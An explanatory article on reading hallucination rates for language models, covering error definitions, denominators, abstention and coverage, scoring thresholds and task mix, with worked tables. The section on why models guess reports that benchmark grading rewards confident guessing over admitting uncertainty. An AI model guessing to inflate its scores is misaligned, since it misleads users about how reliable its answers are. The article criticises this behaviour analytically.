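# Can a single published hallucination rate mean anything? How to read one, check one and label one honestly

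## What a hallucination rate is and what people want from it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces new text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other chatbots run on such models. Their writing is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the model presents it as fact but it is false or not supported by the source the model was given to work from.

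A hallucination rate is meant to measure how often a model hallucinates. Somebody collects answers from the model, counts the hallucinations and divides by a total. AI companies publish rates for their own models, and outside testers publish rates too, often as a single percentage.

### Two kinds of error

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and confidently gave three different answers, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

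Some hallucinations contradict facts about the world. In others, the model is given a document and writes something that the document does not support. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls the first kind factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A model makes a factuality error if it says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. It makes a faithfulness error if it reads an article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' forecasts and writes in its summary that the company beat them. A reader can find the second error by comparing the summary with the article, without knowing anything else about the company.

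An answer can be one kind of error without being the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Test designers therefore have to decide what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

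Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. A user who asks after the Paris Games of 2024 gets the wrong city, but the answer is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* classifies it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. The wider definition counts it as a hallucination.

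*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) counts incoherent and unverified statements as hallucinations, as well as false ones, with a human expert as the judge. It counts them only where the model leaves out qualifying language such as "those symptoms could be a sign of". On the same set of unhedged answers, this definition will therefore give a count at least as high as OpenAI's, and possibly much higher.

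### The vocabulary of a test

Most tests target one of the two kinds of error. A closed-book question requires the model to answer from memory, without search or documents, like the Nobel Prize question with web access switched off. A grounded task supplies a document and requires the answer to stay within it, as in the summary of the revenue article. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) observe in *Hallucinations in LLMs* that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, frequently cover a single task such as question answering or summarization. A rate from a single-task benchmark leaves the other kind of error largely unmeasured.

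A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know", and models differ widely in how often they do this. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and the older o4-mini on 1%. Coverage is the share of questions a model attempts, which was 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

A model's name does not fully identify what the tester ran. The same model can use more or less computation to reason before it replies, run under different standing instructions from its operator (the system prompt), and have or lack search and other tools. A model together with these settings is a configuration. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists "GPT-6 Astra (high)" and "GPT-6 Astra (xhigh)" as separate entries with slightly different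 scores.

Few testers can pay people to read thousands of answers, so many use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of tests from Google, gives an example involving a photograph of a Mexican locomotive. The model under test dated the locomotive to 1945. The judge had a list of facts written by people, which gave the date as 1949, and marked the answer as a contradiction.

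### How a rate is made

Suppose a tester wants to measure closed-book knowledge of transport history and writes the question "In what year did the Aldermoor Canal open?" The canal is invented for this example, in which the standard history gives the year as 1794.

1. The tester chooses the questions. The canal goes in with 999 others, each with its reference answer. A tester who wanted a harder set could keep only questions that other models struggle with, as Cheng and colleagues did for their closed-book test, and the canal might then drop out.
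2. The tester runs a configuration. Here it is a model at low reasoning effort with search off, and it replies that the canal opened in 1796. With search on, the same model might have found the right year. With a system prompt that told it to admit doubt, it might have abstained.
3. A person or a judge model grades the answer. The judge compares 1796 with 1794 and labels the reply wrong. If the model had written that the canal opened in stages between 1794 and 1796, one grader might have accepted it and another marked it as partly right.
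4. The tester counts the errors. The canal adds one to the pile, and the final tally is 600 correct answers, 150 wrong ones and 250 abstentions. Long answers make this step harder, because one answer can contain several false claims.
5. The tester divides by a total. Out of all 1,000 questions, 150 errors make a rate per question of 15%. Out of the 750 questions that the model attempted, they make a rate per attempt of 20%. Out of the 400 responses that were not correct, they make a rate per non-correct response of 37.5%.

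Publishers use all three totals, and the wrong answer about the canal is included in each resulting figure. The choice of what to count in step four can matter as much as the choice of total. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of errors in real ChatGPT use, shows that the company's o3 model made incorrect claims 12.7% of the time and that 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

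One model can have very different hallucination rates depending on these choices. In the same OpenAI chart, 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, contained a major incorrect claim. Vectara, a company that has models summarize articles and checks the results, reported a rate for GPT-5 of more than 10% of summaries. At the launch of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of difficult closed-book questions, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a rate per non-correct response more than three times that of the best model, which puts it above 75%. All of these figures can be right because they measure different things, and a headline that gives only "GPT-5" and a percentage could be based on any of them.

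### Who publishes rates, and what readers do with them

AI companies publish rates for their own models, often in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis run many companies' models through one test. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun similar testing by hand. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and people graded the repeated answers to 22 of those questions. Some firms that sell tools for detecting hallucinations also publish rates. Vectara, for example, ends the post announcing its revised leaderboard with an offer of its detection and correction software.

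Academic researchers publish rates too, usually to show that a new test works, and they sometimes work with companies. *HalluLens*, for example, came from researchers at Meta, which builds models, and at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A commercial interest gives readers reason to ask for all five steps in writing, though it doesn't make a rate wrong.

Readers want different things from these figures. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions people deciding when to rely on AI, members of the public working out which tools to trust, and professionals who hold technology companies to account. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose main example is automated driving, proposes asking what claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions. That question suits all of these readers.

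Someone choosing between two products needs rates measured on the same questions under comparable settings. Which rate is lower matters more than whether the rates are 5% and 10% or 20% and 40%. But a product that hallucinates more often can still be the better choice if fewer of its hallucinations are damaging. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of software that summarizes a doctor's consultation. If it wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but the same mistake about the patient's wife will probably do no harm.

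Someone deciding whether to check an answer has already chosen the product and needs to know how high the hallucination rate is for that sort of question. *HalluWorld* (2026), the benchmark that accompanies Liu and colleagues' definition, tests models in artificial settings whose true state the designers control. In its command-line setting, GPT-5.5 with extended thinking had a hallucination rate of 5.9% overall, but the rate was below 3% on four of the five categories of question and 23.1% on the fifth, which concerned uncertainty. A user guided by the overall rate would check too much in most categories and far too little in the last. Some users will not think to check at all, because they don't know they are using AI. *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025) cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realized it.

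A journalist or regulator who wants to hold a company to a claim needs a record of which configuration was tested, on which questions and on what date, with enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of the scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra. According to a note on the company's page, scores were "the maximum at any effort". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that OpenAI did not always properly explain in the system card how it had run the tests. A best score across settings may be accurate, but it is hard to hold a company to it if outsiders cannot tell which setting produced it and customers may be using another.

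### Three answers

People who build and study these tests disagree about how much a single rate can do.

Some people value a single number because everybody can share it. When Vectara launched its leaderboard in 2023, the company's *Measuring Hallucinations in RAG Systems* described the scores as "something like a FICO score for hallucinations", after the three-digit number that American lenders use to judge borrowers. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and the model answers from them.) Cheng and colleagues' accuracy leaderboard similarly averages four tests, covering images, closed-book questions, search and supplied documents, into one score "to facilitate comparison". They add that the separate scores give the most complete insight, and their results support this. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus have almost equal averages, 52.0 and 51.3,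 but o3 leads on closed-book questions by 57.1% to 30.6%, and Claude leads on supplied documents by 62.1% to 36.2%.

Others think hallucination rates mean much only when reported as a profile by task. Norman and colleagues argue that a test must be "domain-contextualized", meaning that experts in the field where people will use the model help build it from the start. Without those experts, they say, the resulting rates lack validity and practical use. They learned this from a set of 64 questions about medicine and elections. A political practitioner helped write the election questions, but the research team wrote the medical ones from public sources and brought in a physician only for the answers. They compare the error rates they want published to the side effects on a medication label. Artificial Analysis similarly advises its customers to match the model to the use case instead of picking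 the overall leader, though it also publishes an overall ranking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues also reject a single metric for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Their twelve metrics divide reliability by property, such as consistency between runs, and not by subject or task.

The third answer is that a rate means something only if it comes from the deployed product, in the setting where people use it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, object that a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely tells anyone "11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions". They compare today's tests to clinical trials, which show what a compound does under controlled conditions. They want to add something closer to epidemiology, with evidence of how people phrase their questions, whether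 they notice errors, and what happens when they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this view some support, though its evidence is about AI testing in general. It concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

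Schwartz and Waters describe their project, FRAME, as a complement to benchmarks. In its testing environment, large remote panels of people work with commercial AI systems and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. For high-stakes risks, the panels work on proxy tasks to protect participants from harm, so even this testing falls short of real use.

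## Out of what total: denominators and the option to decline

In the canal example, the same 150 wrong answers gave a rate of 15%, 20% or 37.5%, depending on the total. Publishers often print a percentage without the counts, so a reader has to work back from the percentage to the errors. *AA-Omniscience* is a good test to practice on, because Artificial Analysis publishes its formulas and two or three results for each leading model.

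### Four measures from one set of counts

Artificial Analysis uses a judge model to grade every response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or declined. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. An answer of "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question required. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the response counts as declined.

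Let c, w, p and d stand for the numbers of correct, wrong, partial and declined responses, and N for all the questions. Then:

- Rate per question = w / N
- Rate per attempt = w / (c + w + p)
- Rate per non-correct response = w / (w + p + d)
- Net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" to mean the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers. It also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions the model answered correctly, and a net score that runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. To get the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, a reader can multiply the hallucination rate by the percentage of questions the model did not get right.

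A post by Artificial Analysis (2026) gives enough data to calculate all four counts for Claude Fable 5.1. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, and its published hallucination rate was 72.6%. Of the 32.8 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, 72.6%, or 23.8, were wrong answers. Another 2.4 were partial answers, and the model declined the other 6.6. Its hallucination rate was therefore 23.8% per question, 25.5% per attempt and 72.6% per non-correct response, with a net score of about 43.

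For most models, the number of wrong answers has to be estimated from the accuracy and the published rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Google's new model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the first version of the test. Astra, at maximum effort, had an accuracy of 63% and a published rate of 51%. It did not answer 37 of every 100 questions correctly, and 51% of 37 is about 19 wrong answers. Argon, at high effort, had an accuracy of 50% and a published rate of 15%, which makes 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

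The rate per attempt depends on the number of partial answers, which the post does not give. If there were none, Astra was wrong in about 23% of its attempts and Argon in about 13%. If both gave partial answers as often as Fable 5.1 did, each figure would fall by less than one percentage point. The net scores come out at about 44 and 42.5, compared with published scores of 43 and 42. Rounding in the percentages is enough to explain the difference.

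Argon has the lower rate whichever total a reader picks, but its lead varies. Astra's rate is 1.8 times Argon's per attempt, 2.5 times per question and 3.4 times per non-correct response. Astra is a point ahead on net score, because it gave 13 more correct answers per 100 and about 11 more wrong ones.

### When the total changes the winner

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test, a revised set of questions on which Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored two points lower on average. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those two figures is its wrong answers, about 12 per 100 questions. Since it missed 21 questions in every 100, its rate per non-correct response is about 57%. (Rounding in the published figures means that it could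 be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Only an accuracy of about 65% fits both figures, which implies about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. The table compares the four models. Figures marked "about" are derived from the published ones, and the rates per attempt assume no partial answers.

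| Model and test version | Accuracy | Rate per question | Rate per attempt | Rate per non-correct response | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max), v1 | 63% | about 19% | about 23% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), v1 | 50% | about 7.5% | about 13% | 15% | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 13% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max), v1.1 | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% | 50% | 48 |

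Fable 5.2 got more questions right than Opus 5.5 and fewer wrong, and it is hard to think of a user who would be better off with Opus's answers. Yet Opus has the lower "hallucination rate", so sorting the two models by that column would put them in the wrong order.

This happens because the total leaves out correct answers. Suppose the canal model, with its 600 correct answers, 150 wrong ones and 250 abstentions, learned the answers to 100 of the questions it had declined. Its rate per question would stay at 15%, and its rate per attempt would fall from 20% to about 18%. But its rate per non-correct response would rise from 37.5% to 50%, even though it made no new mistakes. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrong has a rate per non-correct response of 100%.

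Similarly, the published rate rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0 to 23.8 per 100 questions, and correct answers rose by the same amount, so the net score did not change.

The metric can also make a weak model look good. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest published rates, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. For every 100 questions, it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Grok 4, with a published rate of 64% and an accuracy of 39%, gave about as many right answers as wrong ones. With no other information, an answer from Grok was therefore slightly more likely to be right than one from Haiku.

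Artificial Analysis still has a reason to publish the metric. It wants to show how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, which helps developers who plan to give the model a search tool. A model like Haiku, which often declines to answer, can pass those questions to the tool, while a model that guesses may never search. But the rate is a flawed measure even of this habit, because each model's rate is based only on the questions it missed. Opus missed about 35 in every 100 and Fable only 21, and Fable's 21 are probably harder on average.

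### "Hallucinates X% of the time"

News reports tend to treat the published rate as a share of all answers. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, at extra-high effort, had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, explaining that the model was more likely to answer when it did not know. The model gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, so a headline saying that GPT-5.5 hallucinates 86% of the time would be false even for this deliberately difficult test.

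A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46 questions in every 100 that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

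You can quickly check any report by adding its accuracy and hallucination rate. If the sum is more than 100%, the hallucination rate is not per question. A sum below 100%, such as Argon's 50% plus 15%, doesn't establish whether the rate is per question.

Low rates can be misread in the same way. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) wrote on the site Auton AI News that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The figure matches the 4% that Artificial Analysis lists for Carbon at medium effort, which is again a share of the responses that were not correct. Carbon's accuracy at high effort was 58%. If accuracy was similar at medium effort, the model gave fewer than two wrong answers per 100 questions, so the article overstated how often Carbon hallucinated on this test. Voss also lists the 4.2% alongside Vectara's rates for summarization, such as 7% for GPT-5.4,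 but these rates aren't comparable because Vectara divides by all the summaries it checks.

The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), in Tom's Hardware, called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate". Six days earlier, Artificial Analysis had ranked Carbon second at high effort, with a hallucination rate of 11% to Argon's 4%. Argon also gave fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, about two to Carbon's four or five.

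Artificial Analysis can be imprecise when describing its own metric. Its post on Fable 5.1 says that, of the questions the model did not get correct, "it attempted to respond in 72.6%". That figure counts only wrong answers. Partial answers are also attempts, and including them raises the share to about 80%.

### Error against coverage

A model that declines more questions makes fewer errors but also gives fewer right answers. Researchers plot this tradeoff as a curve, with coverage (the share of questions the model answers) on the horizontal axis and the error rate per attempted answer on the vertical axis.

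Suppose the tester in the canal example made the model answer all 1,000 questions and give a confidence level for each answer. The tester then sorts the answers from most to least confident and works out what the result would have been if the model had given only the top 300, the top 600 and so on. The numbers below are invented, except for the row for 75% coverage, which repeats the original result.

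| Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Rate per attempt | Rate per non-correct response | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 285 | 15 | 5% | 2% | 27 |
| 60% | 540 | 60 | 10% | 13% | 48 |
| 75% | 600 | 150 | 20% | 37.5% | 45 |
| 100% | 650 | 350 | 35% | 100% | 30 |

All five rows describe one model with the same knowledge. Its published hallucination rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the confidence threshold for answering.

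The shape of the curve depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This model's confidence does so fairly well. Reducing coverage from 75% to 60% removes 90 wrong answers and 60 right ones. Reducing it from 60% to 30% is much less worthwhile, because it removes 45 wrong answers and 255 right ones. If the model's confidence were unrelated to correctness, the rate per attempt would be 35% at every level of coverage, and declining would remove right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

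An ordinary test run gives one point on the curve. Astra attempted about 82% of the questions and got 23% of those wrong, while Argon attempted about 58% and got 13% of those wrong. To match Argon, Astra would have to withdraw about 24 answers per 100 questions, and 11 of those 24 would have to be wrong, which is about twice its error rate across all its attempts. Astra could do this if it can identify its doubtful answers reasonably well, but the published figures do not show whether it can. So Argon may be better at identifying which answers are likely to be wrong, or it may only decline more readily.

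A model that declines every question sits at the far left of the curve. It has no right or wrong answers, so its net score is zero. Artificial Analysis calculated that such a model would have come fourth out of 36 when the test was new, because only three real models scored above zero. Of the real models, the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. The leaders have since moved so far ahead that zero is no longer a respectable score, but a model that declined everything would still rank first on hallucination rate, at 0%.

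Very small models have come near to this. An earlier copy of Artificial Analysis's results page listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12%. The "1B" and "3B" refer to billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and both models are tiny by current standards. On version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, just behind two of Google's strongest models.

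A rate of 1% means that 99% of the responses that were not correct were abstentions or partial answers. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy generally rises with size, so a one-billion-parameter model probably knows few of the answers to questions written for experts and must have declined to answer most of them. Declining is honest and better than guessing, but the model would be a poor source of facts.

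### Why models guess

Strong models rarely decline to answer, which is odd if declining is so easy. *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors, offers a two-part explanation.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model trained on text can know them only if it has seen them often enough. A person's birthday is the standard example. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had only this training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But this does not explain why later training fails to teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

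Kalai and colleagues blame this on the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date and no chance if it abstains. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than one that abstains. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nearly all of them graded this way. Developers compete on these scores, so they end up selecting models that guess. In their view, adding a few specialized hallucination tests will not change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

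OpenAI's own example is the pair of models it ran on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half of the questions, and o4-mini, which declined almost none. Their accuracy was almost the same, 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. Their rates per question were 26% and 75%. A leaderboard of accuracy would put o4-mini first, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers in exchange for two more right ones per 100 questions. (Neither did well. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong in 54% of its attempts.)

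The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model, in the question itself, how confident it needs to be. The instruction sets a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability q of being right can then expect to score

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise to abstain.

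A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75 and 9 points when t = 0.9. If a model assigns an 80% probability to its answer being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points at t = 0.5 and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points at t = 0.75, so it should answer in both cases. At t = 0.9 the expected score is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point, so it should decline.

Across a whole test with no penalty, the canal model gets its best score by answering everything. With a penalty of 1 or 3, its best score in the table is at 60% coverage, and with a penalty of 9 it is at 30%. No single level of caution is right for all purposes, so the threshold has to be stated.

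The net score on *AA-Omniscience* is the same rule with t = 0.5, because a wrong answer cancels one right answer. Artificial Analysis has considered a gentler version in which a wrong answer loses half a point, which would make the threshold one third. Unlike the proposal, its prompt says only that admitting ignorance is "better" than giving a wrong answer, not how much better. One model may therefore answer when it is 50% sure, and another only when it is 90% sure.

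An instruction of this kind is not enough to stop a model from guessing. GPT-5.5 received it and, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, still gave wrong answers to 86% instead of declining. This doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose argument is about habits models acquire in training, before they see such a prompt. A harder problem is that the proposal relies on the model having a usable sense of its own confidence. A penalty of 9 does little good if the model is 95% sure of things that are false.

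Better grading may not make models abstain more often either. A developer can raise a net score by teaching the model more facts, and this seems to account for much of the recent progress. Artificial Analysis attributed GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 largely to knowledge, with only a modest reduction in hallucination.

### What declining costs

Google's recent models show that the number of right answers lost to caution can vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55% on the first version of *AA-Omniscience* and a published hallucination rate of 50%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its successor, Argon, gave 5 fewer right answers per 100 and about 15 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement for most purposes. Carbon, the next model, was somewhat less cautious. On version 1.1, it gave 10 more right answers per 100 than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones.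 The net score rose from 46 for Argon to 54 for Carbon, while the published hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. Someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that Carbon was almost three times worse.

Some replies graded as abstentions also contain useful information. In an example from the grading instructions that Artificial Analysis uses, a model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and Ginet is correct. The judge model has to record this as not attempted, so the reply gets the same score as a flat refusal, although a person with a search engine would much rather have the two names.

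Every question in *AA-Omniscience* has an answer, so a model that abstains always misses a chance to answer correctly, even when abstaining is wise. Real users also ask questions that nobody can answer as worded, because they leave out necessary details or rely on a false premise. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such questions in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions, including some about things that are unknown and some for which the model's information is out of date. They also removed necessary information from problems in existing mathematics and science tests, and a good model should notice that it is missing and say so.

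The 20 models tested often answered when they should have abstained, and larger models were not much better. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help most. A carefully written system prompt led models to abstain more often but did not solve the problem. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are little guide to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The distinction still matters for reading a rate, because a model can be good at declining when it can't recall a date but bad at detecting that a question makes no sense, and a test of one skill won't measure the other.

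A test of only unanswerable questions would have the opposite fault from an accuracy leaderboard, because a model that always declined would get full marks. To catch needless refusals, a tester has to include questions the model can answer and count how many of those it declines. The four grades on *AA-Omniscience* can't identify needless refusals on their own, because a declined question gets the same grade whether or not the model could have answered it.

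### The smallest useful description

Describing a model that is free to decline takes two numbers, the share of all questions it answered correctly and the share it answered wrongly. The remainder is what it declined or answered in part. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Of the questions each model didn't get right, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered a third wrongly and o4-mini answered nearly all wrongly.

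A reader can calculate the net score and the rate per non-correct response from the same pair, and can approximate the rate per attempt. Coverage and the rate per attempt are nearly as informative, and may suit someone who mainly wants to know how far to trust an answer. Accuracy and the rate per non-correct response contain the same information, but people are likely to misread them.

Artificial Analysis uses this last pair in its overall Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for another 5%. A model that declined every question would therefore get 5 of those 15 points. Carbon at high effort and Fable 5.2 would each get about 10, although their net scores are 54 and 67.

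Two numbers do not always settle which model is better. Fable 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5 on both, with more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Astra has more of both than Argon, so the choice between those two depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the penalty for each wrong answer is one right answer, they are practically level. With a penalty of 3, Astra's score falls to about 6 and Argon's to 27.5. With a penalty of 9, both are below zero, Astra at about −107 and Argon at −17.5, and a user with that much to lose would do better to ask neither. Both models might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the penalty.

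## Which questions: how the rate moves with subject and task

The shares of questions that a model answers correctly and wrongly depend on which questions it is asked, so someone with different questions may see very different results. Models are more accurate on some subjects than others, and the designers of each test choose its mix of subjects.

### An overall rate is a weighted average

Suppose a test covers several subjects. For each subject d, let r_d be the model's rate per question and w_d the share of the test's questions on that subject. The shares add up to 1, and the overall rate is

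R = Σ w_d × r_d

The overall rate, R, is the sum of each subject's rate multiplied by its share of the test. The rates depend on the model, but whoever put the test together chose the shares, so R depends on the task mix as much as on the model.

In an invented example, model A gives wrong answers to 30% of law questions, 10% of health questions and 5% of software questions. Model B's rates are 15%, 15% and 12%. At a software company where 10% of the questions are about law, 20% about health and 70% about software, A's overall rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 8.5%, and B's is 12.9%. At a law firm where the shares of law and software are swapped, A's overall rate is 23.5% and B's is 14.7%.

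| Law / health / software | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 8.5% | 12.9% |
| 30% / 20% / 50% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| One third each | 15% | 14% |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 23.5% | 14.7% |

A test with equal numbers of questions on each subject would put B slightly ahead, which is the wrong advice for the software company.

If one model has a lower rate than another in every subject, its overall rate is lower for any mix of subjects. If each has the lower rate in at least one subject, as A and B do here, the mix determines which has the lower overall rate. A publisher that prints the rates by subject lets readers calculate overall rates for their own mix.

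The same arithmetic applies to a real accuracy test, HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 very hard questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got 68% right and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus scored 58% on the knowledge half and Astra 50%. The overall gap of four points is the average of no gap on reasoning and eight points on knowledge, so someone who needs only one of the two skills should use the score for that half.

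With other totals, the weights depend on the model. In a rate per attempt, for example, each subject counts in proportion to how many of its questions the model attempted. If a model declines most law questions, law counts for less in its overall rate, so two models that took the same test can end up with different task mixes.

### Subjects within one test

*AA-Omniscience* covers 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis chose these domains because they are economically important, together accounting for 44% of US wages, and because people increasingly use language models in them. The mix is sensible for a test meant to serve many industries, but it is unlikely to match any one user's questions.

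When the test was new, in late 2025, models from three companies led in the six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score overall and in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose the overall leader would have missed the model that scored best on health questions. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

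For current models, the Artificial Analysis results page colors each domain score from red (lowest) to green (highest). The colors show which models lead in a domain, but calculating the weighted average requires the rates themselves. Outsiders can measure those rates only on a public sample. For the first version of the test, that sample was a tenth of the 6,000 questions, or about 14 per topic, and Artificial Analysis warned that it was too small for reliable results by domain.

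Within a subject, some kinds of answer are also harder than others. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used a language model to write new factual questions from Wikipedia passages and put them to a range of models. On average, the models got 31.7% of the numerical and statistical answers wrong, but fewer than 9% of the years, decades and historical periods. A history test that asked mostly for dates would therefore give a much lower rate than one that asked for populations and casualty figures.

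### Memory, search, documents and images

Results can differ more between tasks than between subjects, as they do across the four parts of Google's FACTS suite (memory, search, supplied documents and images). The scores are accuracies, but for memory and search Cheng and colleagues also report how often each model declined to answer. Subtracting both percentages from 100 gives the approximate number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

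| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 22 | 84 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 31 | 78 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 45 | 65 | 32 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31 | 56 | 73 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 16 | 68 | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16 | 70 | 67 | 12 |

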